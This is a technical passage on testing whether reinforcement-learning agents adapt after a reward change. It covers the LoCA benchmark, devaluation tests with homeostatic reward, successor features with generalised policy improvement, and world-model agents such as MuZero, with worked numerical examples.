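Learning speed is a poor test of whether an agent uses a model, as the middle column shows. Sarsa and the value-iteration agent with five times as many states learn the second task from scratch at about the same rate. After LoCA training, Sarsa still needs thousands of steps to change direction, while the other agent needs none. The slow value-iteration agent learns from scratch more slowly than Q-learning, yet its LoCA regret is also zero.

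Regret from scratch and LoCA regret can move in opposite directions. In another experiment, an agent's model predicted where the agent would be if it kept behaving as usual. Predicting five steps ahead instead of one lowered the regret from scratch (from 42.98 to 34.51) but raised the LoCA regret (from 1.68 to 34.77), because the longer predictions were based on the agent's old route to T1.

Scores above zero are much harder to interpret. The one-step planner with ten times as many states has a LoCA regret of 15.67, slightly worse than Sarsa's 14.92, so a tester could not tell from those two numbers alone which agent had a model.

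### From regret to a yes or no

Wan and colleagues kept the tasks but stopped using regret as the score. They objected mainly that a regret above zero measures learning in the third phase, when the agent can visit the whole environment again. Almost any reinforcement-learning agent can adapt under those conditions, and its speed depends on its representation and exploration as well as on any model it has.

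They also had practical objections. The score depends heavily on where the test episodes start and on the cut-off for reaching T2. In an environment with random transitions, even the best possible agent sometimes reaches the wrong terminal, so its regret would not be zero.

In their version, the tester measures the agent's average return during the relearning phase itself, from starting points across the whole environment, and the third phase becomes an optional check. The tester then compares this return with that of the best policy for the task. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues estimate the best policy's return by training a stable method from every part of the environment until it stops improving.

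| Near-best return on the original task? | Near-best return after relearning? | Near-best return after full experience of the new task? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not needed | Adaptive |
| Yes | No | Yes | Non-adaptive; the agent can learn the new task but did not carry the change to distant states |
| Yes | No | No | Non-adaptive, but the cause may be a simple fault, such as a learning rate that has decayed too far |
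| No | Any | Any | No assessment |

The tester should compare an agent's return with a baseline as well as the maximum. In the 23-square corridor, an agent that never adapts keeps walking to T1 and collects 1, while the best agent walks to T2 and collects 2. Averaged over all the squares, the first agent earns exactly half as much as the second, so the baseline for no adaptation is 50 per cent of the maximum. An agent that doesn't adapt can even outscore one whose behaviour has changed. In one of Wan and colleagues' experiments, Sarsa kept going to T1 and earned more than two simple planners that wandered back and forth. The tester should therefore record which terminal the agent reaches as well as its return.

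Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose two harder variants. The first adds random noise to every reward, so the agent has to distinguish a lasting drop from an unlucky sample. The second also makes the area around T1 slippery during relearning, with a slip probability of 0.2. The slipping changes some transitions but doesn't test transition revaluation, because the best choice elsewhere is still T2 with or without it.

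### How the change reaches the agent

A tester who reports that an agent failed has to explain how the agent could have passed. There are four possible routes for updating an agent's behavior: weight updates, stored experience, memory or context, and an input that specifies the reward or goal.

If the agent keeps updating its weights during relearning, the new reward changes the network, and the tester checks whether the agent then chooses differently elsewhere. If different places share weights, a changed choice may reflect generalisation between similar-looking places or damage to what the agent knew before. An agent that plans at each choice can use its updated model, while a model-free agent has only its updated values or policy.

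Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues describe a dilemma for agents that train on random samples from a replay buffer: old experience can be outdated, but discarding it can also remove experience the agent still needs. Suppose a full buffer holds 100,000 steps and discards the oldest first. After 10,000 steps of relearning, 90 per cent of its contents still come from before the change, including many visits to T1 that paid 4. After 100,000 steps, the outdated visits are gone, but so is every record of T2. A longer relearning phase is therefore not always fairer, and the tester should measure performance at several points during it.

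Emptying the buffer when the reward changes removes outdated records, but it also gives the agent help it wouldn't normally get in LoCA, where nothing signals that the task has changed. Wan and colleagues tested the world-model agents PlaNet and DreamerV2 with and without emptying the buffer, and neither agent adapted well in either case.

A meta-learned agent can learn about the change through its recurrent memory or context while its weights stay fixed. In that case, its memory must carry over from the relearning episodes to the test. Many training programs clear the memory at the start of each episode. If the tester leaves that setting on, the agent starts the test with no memory of the relearning episodes.

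The last route is an input that specifies the current reward or goal. The tester can change this input without a relearning phase. Success shows that the agent can act on a value it has been given, which is easier than discovering the new value in one place and applying it in another.

A deployed policy may have none of these routes. Suppose its weights $w$ are fixed, it has no memory, and its only input is the current camera image $o$. Devaluing the prize beyond hall A changes neither the weights nor the view of the lobby, so the action probabilities $\pi_w(a \mid o)$ stay the same. The policy would fail however much it had learned about the halls in training, and the tester could have worked this out without running the test.

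### Making an outcome's worth observable

A fairer test for a fixed network makes the outcome's worth depend on something the agent can observe, such as an internal need. Food is then worth less to a full agent, just as pellets are to a rat that has eaten.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a way of defining reward that does this. The agent has internal levels $h_i$, such as energy and water, and each level has an ideal value $h_i^*$. The drive $d$ measures how far the agent is from its ideal state $H^*$:

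$$d(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^m\right)^{1/n}$$

The reward for an outcome that changes the levels $H$ by $K$ is the resulting reduction in drive, $d(H) - d(H+K)$. The exponents $m$ and $n$ set how sharply the drive grows with the shortfall.

With $m=4$, $n=2$ and energy as the only need, the drive is the square of the shortfall. A meal that supplies 3 units is worth $36 - 9 = 27$ to an agent 6 units short, 9 to an agent 3 units short, and $-9$ to one that is already full. Thirst can also devalue food. If an agent is 3 units short of energy and 6 units short of water, its drive is $\sqrt{3^4 + 6^4} \approx 37.1$ before the meal and 36 after it, so the meal is worth about 1.1. A tester can therefore devalue food by feeding the agent beforehand or by making it thirsty, without changing the routes.

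Researchers have combined this kind of reward with deep networks. Yoshida and colleagues survey systems that include a real robot and agents that take camera images as input, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to feeding over long periods. Most of this research tests whether an agent can keep its internal state stable, not whether it passes a devaluation test.

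In *Neural Networks With Motivation*, Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to move around a grid of four rooms that provide water, food, sleep and play. Entering a room gives a reward equal to the current level of the matching need and resets that need to zero, while the other needs rise by one at each step up to a limit. The network receives the agent's position and its four need levels. The agent learned to circulate through all four rooms when the limit was high, and to step back and forth between two when the limit was low.

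As a control, the experimenters replaced the need inputs with zeros, but the needs still determined the rewards. Only one of 41 such networks learned to circulate, although circulating was the best strategy in most runs. The need inputs therefore strongly affected what the networks learned.

A single network then learned to handle limits from 1 to 10, with the limit as an extra input. It switched strategy when the limit changed, with no change in its weights. At a limit of 15, which was not in its training, it circulated with an extra pause and earned 3.36 per step, compared with the 3.33 its usual circuit would have earned. The new strategy was sensible, but an advantage of less than one per cent at a single new setting is weak evidence of general flexibility.

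An agent trained on every need in every place may have learned a separate habit for each combination, so the tester should hold some combinations back. Suppose four coloured lobbies each have food behind one door and water behind another. The agent trains in the red and green lobbies both when hungry and when thirsty, but in the blue lobby only when thirsty and in the yellow lobby only when hungry. The tester then makes it hungry in the blue lobby. To know where the food is, the agent must sometimes have gone through the food door there while thirsty during training.

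With only two outcomes, the agent could still pass by taking the opposite door from the one it takes when thirsty. Adding a third door with a third outcome rules out that strategy.

Scoring decisions in pairs also helps to expose habits. *EVOKE* (2026) used 812 pairs of goals to test language-model agents in 134 games not used in their training. The two goals in a pair shared the same situation, history and available actions, but no action helped with both. The agent scored only if it chose correctly for each goal. The baseline agent solved 19.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.3 per cent for random choice. In more than half of its errors, it picked the action that was correct for the other goal. Counting these errors separately distinguishes an agent that ignores the goal from one that makes other mistakes. The same method suits the lobby, where an agent that always turns left gets half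 of the single decisions right but none of the pairs.

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, ran a devaluation test on a deep agent that receives its goal as a picture. The agent is a simulated robot with a camera in a T-shaped maze, where the left exit pays 1,000 and the right exit pays 500. It computes a habitual intention $z_p$ from what it sees. It also searches for a goal-directed intention $z_q$ whose predicted result matches the goal picture, and acts on an average of the two:

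$$z = \frac{z_p/\sigma_p^2 + z_q/\sigma_q^2}{1/\sigma_p^2 + 1/\sigma_q^2}$$

The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_q$ express how uncertain each intention is, and the more certain intention counts for more. For example, suppose an intention is a single number, with $-1$ for left and $+1$ for right, and the goal-directed intention points right with $\sigma_q = 0.5$. If a weak habit points left with $\sigma_p = 1$, the weighted average is $+0.6$ and the robot goes right. Once practice has reduced $\sigma_p$ to 0.25, the average is $-0.6$ and the robot goes left.

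To imitate devaluation, the experimenters switched the goal picture from the left exit to the right one and looked at the first two trials. They used 50 separately trained agents for each length of training. Agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training shifted significantly to the right exit, but the shift was less obvious after 160,000 or 320,000 steps.

This resembles the effect of overtraining in rats, but the agent was designed so that a habit and a goal compete, so the result does not show that ordinary deep agents form habits with practice. It also does not show whether the agent could have worked out where to go from the lost reward alone, because the experimenters supplied the new goal. Testers can still borrow the idea of varying the amount of training, since a single training length might test an agent only before or only after its behaviour has become rigid.

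### Controls

A result is hard to interpret without the following checks:

- The agent must perform well on the original task. If it never reliably reached T1, its failure to change direction later says nothing about adaptation.
- The agent must be able to learn the new task when it can train everywhere. Otherwise the difficulty may lie in the task itself or in a learning rate that has fallen too low.
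- The agent must have learned the new reward. Every path inside the LoCA region ends at T1, so behaviour there cannot show this. The tester can inspect the agent's reward prediction or value estimate, or add a choice inside the region that depends on the new reward.
- A comparison group should go through the same relearning phase with the reward unchanged. If these agents also start heading for T2, being confined to one region has disrupted what they had learned.
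- The tester should train several agents from different random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the chance events in training.

The comparison group serves the same purpose as the second food in Adams and Dickinson's experiment with rats. Suppose 90 per cent of agents choose T2 after the reward falls, but so do 40 per cent of the comparison group. Only the difference of 50 percentage points can be attributed to the new reward.

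The number of seeds limits how general a claim can be. A thousand test episodes with one trained network measure that network precisely but provide little information about how another would perform. If ten out of ten networks pass, the true failure rate could still be up to about 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. With 50 out of 50, that limit falls to about 6 per cent. Repeated trials of the same network do not count as extra networks. Han and colleagues treated two trials from each of 50 agents as 100 observations, which makes their statistical tests look somewhat stronger than they are.

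The choice of settings can also bias the result. In their Mountain Car experiments, Wan and colleagues tried many settings, kept those that did well on the original task, and reported the one that did best after relearning. This gives each method its best chance, which makes a failure more convincing but a pass less convincing, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. The tester should therefore repeat any pass with the chosen settings and new seeds.

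## Testing model-free and successor-based agents

A table-based Q-learner fails the lobby test because walks from hall A never change its value for turning left. A deep agent may or may not fail in the same way, depending on how its updates in hall A affect its values in the lobby.

### Why a value network keeps choosing the old prize

The standard deep version of Q-learning is the deep Q-network (DQN). As Jensen sets out, training compares the network's value for an action with a target and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error:

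$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Q_\theta(s,a) - \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s',a')\right)\right]^2$$

Here $\theta'$ is an older copy of the weights, which the program holds fixed for a while so that the target doesn't change with every update. If the network trains only on its latest steps, the value of walking on from hall A falls to 0, and then the error disappears and learning stops. The correct target for turning left is now also 0, but the program computes targets only for the steps it trains on, and none of those starts in the lobby. Turning left therefore keeps its old value of 9, which is higher than the 3.6 for turning right.

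A policy network, which outputs action probabilities instead of values, has the same problem. Training makes an action less likely when it turns out worse than expected, but during relearning the worse-than-expected outcomes follow only actions in hall A, not the choice of door.

This account ignores generalisation. An update with error $\delta$ at one state and action also shifts the value of every other state and action, by roughly

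$$\Delta Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a}) \approx \eta\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\tilde{s},\tilde{a}) \cdot \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

where $\nabla_\theta Q$ lists how strongly each weight affects the value. The more the two choices depend on the same weights, the more an update to one moves the other.

In a simple case, the value is a weighted sum of fixed features, and each choice's feature vector has length 1. The overlap $k$ between two choices is the dot product of their vectors. Lowering the value of walking on from hall A by 10 then lowers the value of any other choice by $10k$, where $k$ is that choice's overlap with walking on. If the left door has the same red wallpaper as hall A, its overlap might be 0.7 and the right door's 0.1. The left door's value falls to $9 - 7 = 2$ and the right door's to $3.6 - 1 = 2.6$, so the agent turns right and passes. If both doors have an overlap of 0.7, the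 values are 2 and $-3.4$, and the agent turns left. The agent switches to the right door only if the left door's overlap exceeds the right door's by more than 0.54.

The agent in the first case passed because of the wallpaper. A tester can check for this by training a second group of agents in a building where the right door matches hall A. Agents that connect the left door with the devalued prize will pass in both buildings, while agents that rely on the matching wallpaper will pass only in the first.

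Replay complicates the prediction further, because some of the steps in a DQN's buffer start in the lobby. Suppose the buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps of an agent that almost always turned left, half of them from the lobby and half from hall A. Relearning adds only hall A steps. If a fraction $q$ of the hall A steps in the buffer still show the old reward, the network's estimates settle at the average, which is $10q$ for walking on and $9q$ for turning left. Turning left becomes the worse choice when $q$ drops below 0.4, after about 43,000 relearning steps. The buffer then still contains about 28,500 steps from the lobby. With enough updates and little overlap between the rooms, a DQN would therefore fail if relearning stopped after 20,000 steps but pass if it stopped after 60,000.

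### Deep agents after a change

Jensen tested agents in a small simulated grid where, at episode 40, the goal moved to another square and its old square began to give a penalty of 5. An agent that used stored state values and could look one step ahead adapted far more slowly than a planner and a successor-based agent. The comparison was uneven because the other two received the new reward function directly, while this agent had to find the changes by visiting the squares. This agent also used a table rather than a neural network.

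Recent experiments on deep agents mostly measure how fast the agents recover when they can train on the whole changed task. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), an agent using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common model-free method, trained for a million steps to make a simulated runner called HalfCheetah run forward, after which only running backward earned reward. The agent's returns recovered with further training. Eight runs with a technique called reward inflation recovered faster than eight without it, though the difference was only just significant ($p = 0.044$) and mostly disappeared later in training. Because the new reward applied wherever the runner went, the experiment could not test whether an agent that learns of a reward change in one place changes its choices elsewhere.

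*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested agents on games that changed partway through training and let them continue learning. After the sign of the reward flipped, A2C, a standard policy-learning agent, and Disco, an agent that learns by a rule that a machine discovered, both finished with scores close to the maximum. These final scores don't measure how quickly the agents adapted, because an agent that adapted at once and one that needed all the remaining training could both get them.

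In the same study, the experimenters reversed the effects of the actions in a simple catching game, which is a transition change. Disco then beat a DQN by 0.516 on a measure of performance over the whole period after the switch. Disco trailed by 0.090 when the DQN had a replay buffer of matched capacity, and by 0.315 when the experimenters emptied the DQN's buffer at the switch. Much of the DQN's apparent inflexibility therefore came from training on outdated steps. Emptying the buffer did little harm here because the agent could play the whole game afterwards, which the relearning phase of a LoCA test does not allow.

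Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained agents on altered Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 games, and the others lost more. About 130 people also played one game each, and their average scores rose on 13 of the 15.

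In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can use the paddle's height to estimate the ball's. Blüml and colleagues made this cue useless by having the opponent stand still after each return. The agents had scored well on the original game by using a correlation that held only in that version.

These results show that deep agents can generalise badly, but they don't test reward revaluation. Most of the alterations changed a game's appearance or rules rather than the value of an outcome, and the agents had no relearning phase. The comparison also favoured people, who could learn during their 15 minutes on the new version while the agents' weights stayed fixed. Although IMPALA's scores fell sharply, it still averaged above the expert human score on the altered games.

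### Splitting value into features and weights

A successor-based agent passes the lobby test, but its table of expected visits cannot cover every possible camera image. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the states with a short list of features $\phi$, such as the amounts of food and water that a step provides. The reward is the features times a vector of weights $\mathbf{w}$, which gives the current worth of one unit of each:

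$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')^\top \mathbf{w}$$

The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. Since $\mathbf{w}$ is the same at every step, it can come outside the sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_{t+1}\right]^\top \mathbf{w} = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top \mathbf{w}$$

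The agent can learn $\psi$ by Q-learning or with a DQN, using the features in place of the reward. It learns $\mathbf{w}$ by regressing the rewards it receives on the features it observes. When $\mathbf{w}$ changes, the values change in every state at once, including states the agent hasn't visited since the change.

The new values are still those of the old policy. Carvalho and colleagues call them a good first guess, because the best policy for the new reward may be one the agent has never followed.

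### Choosing among stored policies

Barreto and colleagues' remedy is to store several policies, each with its own successor features. Suppose the left door of the lobby leads to a hall with two exits, one to 10 units of food and the other to 4 units of water. The right door leads to a hall with exits to 6 units of food and 8 units of water. The agent has learned a food policy, from training with $\mathbf{w} = (1,0)$, and a water policy, from training with $\mathbf{w} = (0,1)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its successor features in the lobby are:

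| Policy after the first door | Left door: food, water | Right door: food, water |
|---|---|---|
| Food policy | 9, 0 | 5.4, 0 |
| Water policy | 0, 3.6 | 0, 7.2 |

If food becomes worthless and water is worth 1 per unit, both doors have a value of 0 under the food policy. These values reflect the change in food's worth but give an agent with only that policy no basis for choosing a door. Under the water policy, the left door is worth 3.6 and the right door 7.2, so an agent with both policies turns right.

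Generalised policy improvement (GPI) is the rule for combining them. For each action, the agent computes the value under every stored policy $\pi_i$ and keeps the highest. It then takes the action whose highest value is largest:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top \mathbf{w}$$

It repeats this calculation at every step, so it can follow one policy in the first hall and another later. Barreto and colleagues prove that if the successor features and weights are exact, the resulting policy performs at least as well from every state as any stored policy.

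They also prove a limit on how much the agent loses compared with the best policy for the new task. If $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the value estimates, $\phi_{\max}$ the length of the longest feature vector and $\mathbf{w}_j$ the weights for stored policy $j$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert \mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_j\rVert+\epsilon\right)$$

An agent should therefore do well on a task close to one it has already learned. However, the theorem's limit on the loss is often too loose to predict a test result. If food and water are both worth 1 in the example, the nearest stored weights are a distance of 1 away and the longest feature vector has length 10. With exact estimates, the limit is then $20 \times 10 \times 1 = 200$, although the best prize in the building is worth 10.

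In the first experiment, an agent collected objects in four connected rooms on the way to a goal. The reward for each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The successor-feature agents earned more than twice as much reward on average as a method that reused old policies in another way, which in turn earned about twice as much as Q-learning. These averages include reward earned as the agents learned each new task, so they show faster overall learning but not how the agents chose on their first attempt after a change.

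The second experiment comes closer to a revaluation test. An agent controlling a simulated two-jointed arm trained on only four of 12 targets. A DQN learned the successor features, and the experimenters supplied a $\mathbf{w}$ that specified the current target. As the agent trained on the four targets, its performance on the other eight also improved, even though it had no policy for them. But its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the experimenters had built the test outcomes into them before training began.

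### Changing a distant reward in a deep network

Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, built a network that learned its features from pixels. One part computed the features, another predicted successor features for each action, and a third estimated $\mathbf{w}$ from the rewards. A fourth reconstructed the image from the features, which forced them to keep enough detail to tell states apart. The agent learned a grid maze and a four-room map in the video game Doom about as well as a DQN.

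After training the agent in the maze, the experimenters raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 3 without moving the goal. They then updated only $\mathbf{w}$, and the value of the best action at the far corner quickly reached its new level. With their discount factor of 0.99, the value at a start 20 steps from the goal should rise by about $2 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 1.64$. The agent can compute this increase from its stored features once $\mathbf{w}$ is updated.

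The experiment shows that a deep network can separate predictions of what will happen from what those outcomes are worth, well enough to revise the value of a state far from the goal. It does not show that the agent changes its choices, because the goal was already the best destination and an agent that ignored the higher reward would have taken the same route. Adding a second goal worth 2 would make this a behavioural test, since the agent should then change its destination from many starting points when the first goal rises from 1 to 3.

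### Places the old policy rarely visits

In one of Jensen's simulations, a successor-based agent fails policy revaluation. The agent had learned to go right from its starting position, towards the larger reward, and then received a new reward function with a large reward in one of the two left-hand corners. It switched to going left when the reward was in the top corner, where its old policy led after a step to the left, but kept going right when the reward was in the bottom corner, which that policy rarely reached.

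Storing more policies helps, but the same problem can return. The right-hand hall in the food and water example could have a third exit with 5 units of food and 7 of water. Neither stored policy uses it, because the food policy leads to 6 units of food and the water policy leads to 8 units of water. If each unit of food and water is now worth 1, the new exit gives a reward of 12, the highest in the building, and is worth 10.8 from the lobby.

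But GPI values the right-hand door at only 7.2, because both stored policies would use one of the other exits. It values the left door at 9, so the agent wrongly turns left. If the tester places the agent in the right-hand hall, next to the prize, it correctly takes the new exit, because its successor features there include the direct result of each action.

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters as learning continues. Their agent stored one set of successor features and moved around a 10-by-10 grid while the goal rotated through the four corners. With 100 episodes per goal, it averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for a similar agent that learned action values directly.

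That result depended on renewed exploration. After each change, the experimenters made the agent act almost at random, then gradually reduced the randomness. In another run, with 400 episodes per goal, the agent took random actions 30 per cent of the time throughout. It learned to reach the first corner but hit the 200-step limit when trying to reach the next one. It solved the task easily when a goal like the first came back.

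Lehnert and colleagues conclude that successor features learned for one optimal policy are only a starting point for finding another. But their agent may have failed for a simpler reason, since it also kept its estimate of the first reward and may rarely have reached the new goal. Jensen's simulation isolates the limitation of successor features better because his agent had the new reward function.

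One response is to train a single network that takes a description of the policy as an extra input. Carvalho and colleagues explain that such a network can estimate successor features for policies it has not stored, though its accuracy is limited by how well it generalises between policies. Later methods pretrain on a wide range of policies without any reward. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) instead proposes learning features that predict the rewards from any sequence of actions. An agent can plan with those features, which makes it model-based.

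### Outcomes without a feature

A new $\mathbf{w}$ can only change the value of something the features describe. Suppose the lobby also has a door to a toy, which had no value during training. If the features record only food and water, the toy's features are $(0,0)$, so its value is 0 for any $\mathbf{w}$. The agent would have to learn a new feature to value the toy, even if it had walked past the toy many times.

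Features can also describe an outcome in a form that doesn't suit the reward. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) points out that successor features are accurate only when the reward is a weighted sum of the features. It gives the example of a reward that peaks at a preferred feature value $a$, $R(\phi) = \exp(-(\phi-a)^2)$, which a weighted sum fits poorly.

Suppose the feature is room temperature on some scale and the preferred value is 1. One route passes through two rooms at 1, and another passes through one at 0 and one at 2. Ignoring discounting, the feature total is 2 on both routes, so any $\mathbf{w}$ gives them the same value. The true rewards are 2 for the first route and about 0.74 for the second. The agent summed the temperatures before their rewards were available, and the individual temperatures can't be recovered from the sum.

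Designers can make each feature predict the reward on a different training task, as Carvalho and colleagues describe. The features then cover any new task whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards. A tester should state which outcomes the features included and who chose them, because giving the agent a feature for the test outcome solves part of the problem for it.

### Being given the new weights or finding them

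An agent may receive the new $\mathbf{w}$ from the tester, infer it during a relearning phase, or have to find the changed reward by exploring. Barreto and colleagues assume in their theory that the agent already has $\mathbf{w}$, but in their four-room experiment the agent learned $\mathbf{w}$ from rewards.

Inferring $\mathbf{w}$ can fail even when the agent predicts the reward in the relearning region perfectly. Take the three-exit hall again, with food and water both worth 1, and suppose food becomes worthless. During relearning, the tester shows the agent only the mixed prize of 5 food and 7 water, which now pays 7 instead of 12. Many weight vectors fit that reward. Starting from $(1,1)$, gradient updates reach

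$$\mathbf{w} = (1,1) - \frac{5}{74}(5,7) \approx (0.66,\ 0.53)$$

because $5^2 + 7^2 = 74$. These weights predict the reward of 7 correctly, but they spread the loss over food and water. Back in the lobby, the agent values the left door at about 5.96 and the right door at 3.79 and goes for the worthless food. The true weights, $(0,1)$, would have sent it right. The tester can prevent this by including a food-only prize in the relearning phase.

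Exploration was the main obstacle in the reward-switch experiment in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (Sargent, Barry and colleagues, 2022). Five table-based agents learned three grid mazes for 10,000 episodes. The reward then moved to a second location, and the agents had another 10,000 episodes to relearn. One agent, t-SR, learned successor representations for actions it could repeat up to seven times in a row. Another, skip Q-learning, could also repeat actions but stored ordinary action values.

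These two agents learned at about the same rate before the reward moved, but t-SR then changed its policy much faster. In the hardest maze it adapted about 3.5 times as fast as the next fastest agent, averaged over 50 seeds. A successor-based agent with a learning rate of 1 for rewards needs only one visit to the empty goal to lower the value of every route there. A Q-learner corrects the value of at most one more step of the old route on each trip, so it keeps returning to the old location and has less chance of finding the new one.

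In the hardest maze, the agents that had not learned when to repeat actions, including two successor-based agents, did not on average find the best policy within 10,000 episodes. Sargent and colleagues conclude that success depends on discovering the new reward, which t-SR's long runs of repeated actions made more likely. An agent can be slow in such an experiment even if it would change course immediately after finding the reward.

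A tester can find the source of a failure by running the test on two copies of the same trained agent. The first copy learns the new reward in the relearning phase, and the second receives the correct $\mathbf{w}$ directly. If only the second passes, the agent failed to infer $\mathbf{w}$. If both fail, the successor features are at fault, either because the stored policies rarely reach the outcome or because the features do not describe it.

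## Testing agents that learn a world model

MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all learn a world model, but none of them passed LoCA, a test in which the reward at terminal T1 drops from 4 to 1 and the agent then trains only in a small region around T1. An agent that has learned where its actions lead and what reward each state gives should be able to change its behavior as soon as one reward changes. To do this in LoCA, its model has to stay accurate in places the agent no longer visits, and the agent has to take the new reward at T1 into account when choosing actions there.

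### Three planners in a grid

Wan and colleagues compared three table-based planners in a LoCA grid where the agent's action had a 25 per cent chance of giving way to a random one. Each planner stored a value $V(s)$ for every square and made one planning update per step. With a one-step model, the update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \sum_{s'} \hat{T}(s'|s,a)\left[\hat{R}(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

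where $\hat{R}$ and $\hat{T}$ are the learned rewards and transition probabilities. The first planner applied this update to a square it picked at random from the whole grid. The second applied it only to the square it was standing on. The third picked squares at random, but its model predicted two steps ahead instead of one.

All three learned the original task about equally well. After relearning, only the first headed for T2.

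The second planner failed despite having a correct model because, during relearning, it stood only on squares near T1 and updated only their values. Suppose the squares form a corridor without random moves, the discount factor is 0.97, and the relearning region is the three squares nearest T1. Relearning lowers the value of the third square to 0.94, while the fourth and fifth keep their old values of 3.65 and 3.54. The planner looks one step ahead. From the fourth square, entering the region is worth 0.91 and stepping away is worth 3.43, so it steps away. From the fifth, going back to the fourth is worth 3.54 and going on to the sixth is worth 3.33, so it goes back. The planner therefore keeps moving between the fourth and fifth squares and never reaches either terminal.

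Both failed planners spent most of their test episodes going back and forth like this and usually earned no reward. Model-free Sarsa therefore earned more than they did, even though it still walked to the devalued T1.

The first planner succeeds because its random updates slowly spread the effect of the change at T1 to squares further away. When it first updates the fourth square, the value drops only from 3.65 to 3.43, because the fifth square still has a high value. The fifth square then drops to 3.33, and the values keep falling a few per cent at a time until heading for T2 has the higher value. The relearning phase lasted 50,000 steps, or about 500 updates for each of the roughly 100 squares. This planner could also have failed if the phase had been much shorter.

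### Models that assume the old policy

The third planner updated squares everywhere but had the wrong kind of model. Its two-step model predicted where the agent would be two steps after taking an action, without specifying the second action. The planner learned these predictions while heading for T1. If it stood ten squares from T1 and stepped towards T2, its usual policy brought it straight back, so the model predicted that a step towards T2 would leave the agent where it started. Apart from occasional exploratory moves, the model contained no way to get closer to T2. Relearning couldn't correct this because it took place only near T1.

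The successor representation has the same weakness, since its expected state visits are also calculated under the old policy. A one-step model avoids this because the planner chooses the action at every step.

Even one extra step of prediction sharply raised LoCA regret in an experiment by van Seijen and colleagues. Regret was 1.68 thousand steps with a one-step model, 24.87 thousand with a two-step model and 34.77 thousand with a five-step model. All three agents updated only the value of their current square, which explains why even the one-step agent had some regret.

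### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. It converts what it observes into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and predicts the reward and next hidden state for any action. Before each move, it searches through these predicted futures. A policy network suggests promising actions to search, and a value network estimates the rewards still to come where each line of search stops.

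Van Seijen and colleagues ran MuZero on the LoCA version of Mountain Car, in which a cart that has learned to climb to the hilltop should switch to stopping in the valley. MuZero's lowest LoCA regret was 2.24 thousand steps, compared with 7.30 thousand for Sarsa. Sarsa learned the second task from scratch faster (12.55 against 15.21 thousand), so learning speed alone does not explain MuZero's advantage. But MuZero did not adapt fully, which would have given a regret of 0, even though Mountain Car is much easier than Go, which MuZero can play.

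The result depended heavily on how much random noise MuZero mixes into the policy network's suggestions at the start of each search. Regret was 5,930 with noise at 0.1, 2,240 at 0.2 and 4,350 at 0.4. At 0.6 and above, MuZero no longer learned the correct policy. Doubling the number of simulated futures per search from 50 to 100 made little difference.

The search rule suggests why noise might matter so much. In each simulation, MuZero tries the action with the highest score:

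$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value the search has found so far for action $a$, $\pi(a)$ is the probability the policy network assigns to $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$, $N$ is the total number of tries, and $c$ is nearly constant. After the search, MuZero favours the action it tried most.

Suppose the prize on the left of the lobby has become worthless, and the search correctly finds a value of 0 for turning left and treats the untried right door as 0 too. The policy network still reflects the old training and gives left a probability of 0.98 and right 0.02. The search first tries the right door when $0.98/(1+N(\text{left}))$ drops below 0.02, which takes 49 tries of the left door. With 50 simulations, right gets a single try and MuZero almost certainly turns left. If 20 per cent noise that favours the two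 doors equally on average is mixed in, the probabilities become 0.884 and 0.116. The search then tries the right door after only seven tries of the left, which leaves enough simulations to find the prize there and concentrate on that door.

Wan and colleagues point to a different cause. Whenever MuZero visits a state, it stores the value that its search gives that state. It later trains the value network on returns that end in one of these stored values. During relearning, the stored values for states outside the T1 region don't change, so however often MuZero replays its old trips, it trains on values from when the reward at T1 was 4. This is a variant of the second grid planner's problem, where values change only in places the agent visits.

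MuZero has an option called reanalyse that could help. It reruns the search on old trajectories with the latest network, which produces fresh values to train on (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*). Running LoCA with and without reanalyse would show how much of the failure comes from stored values.

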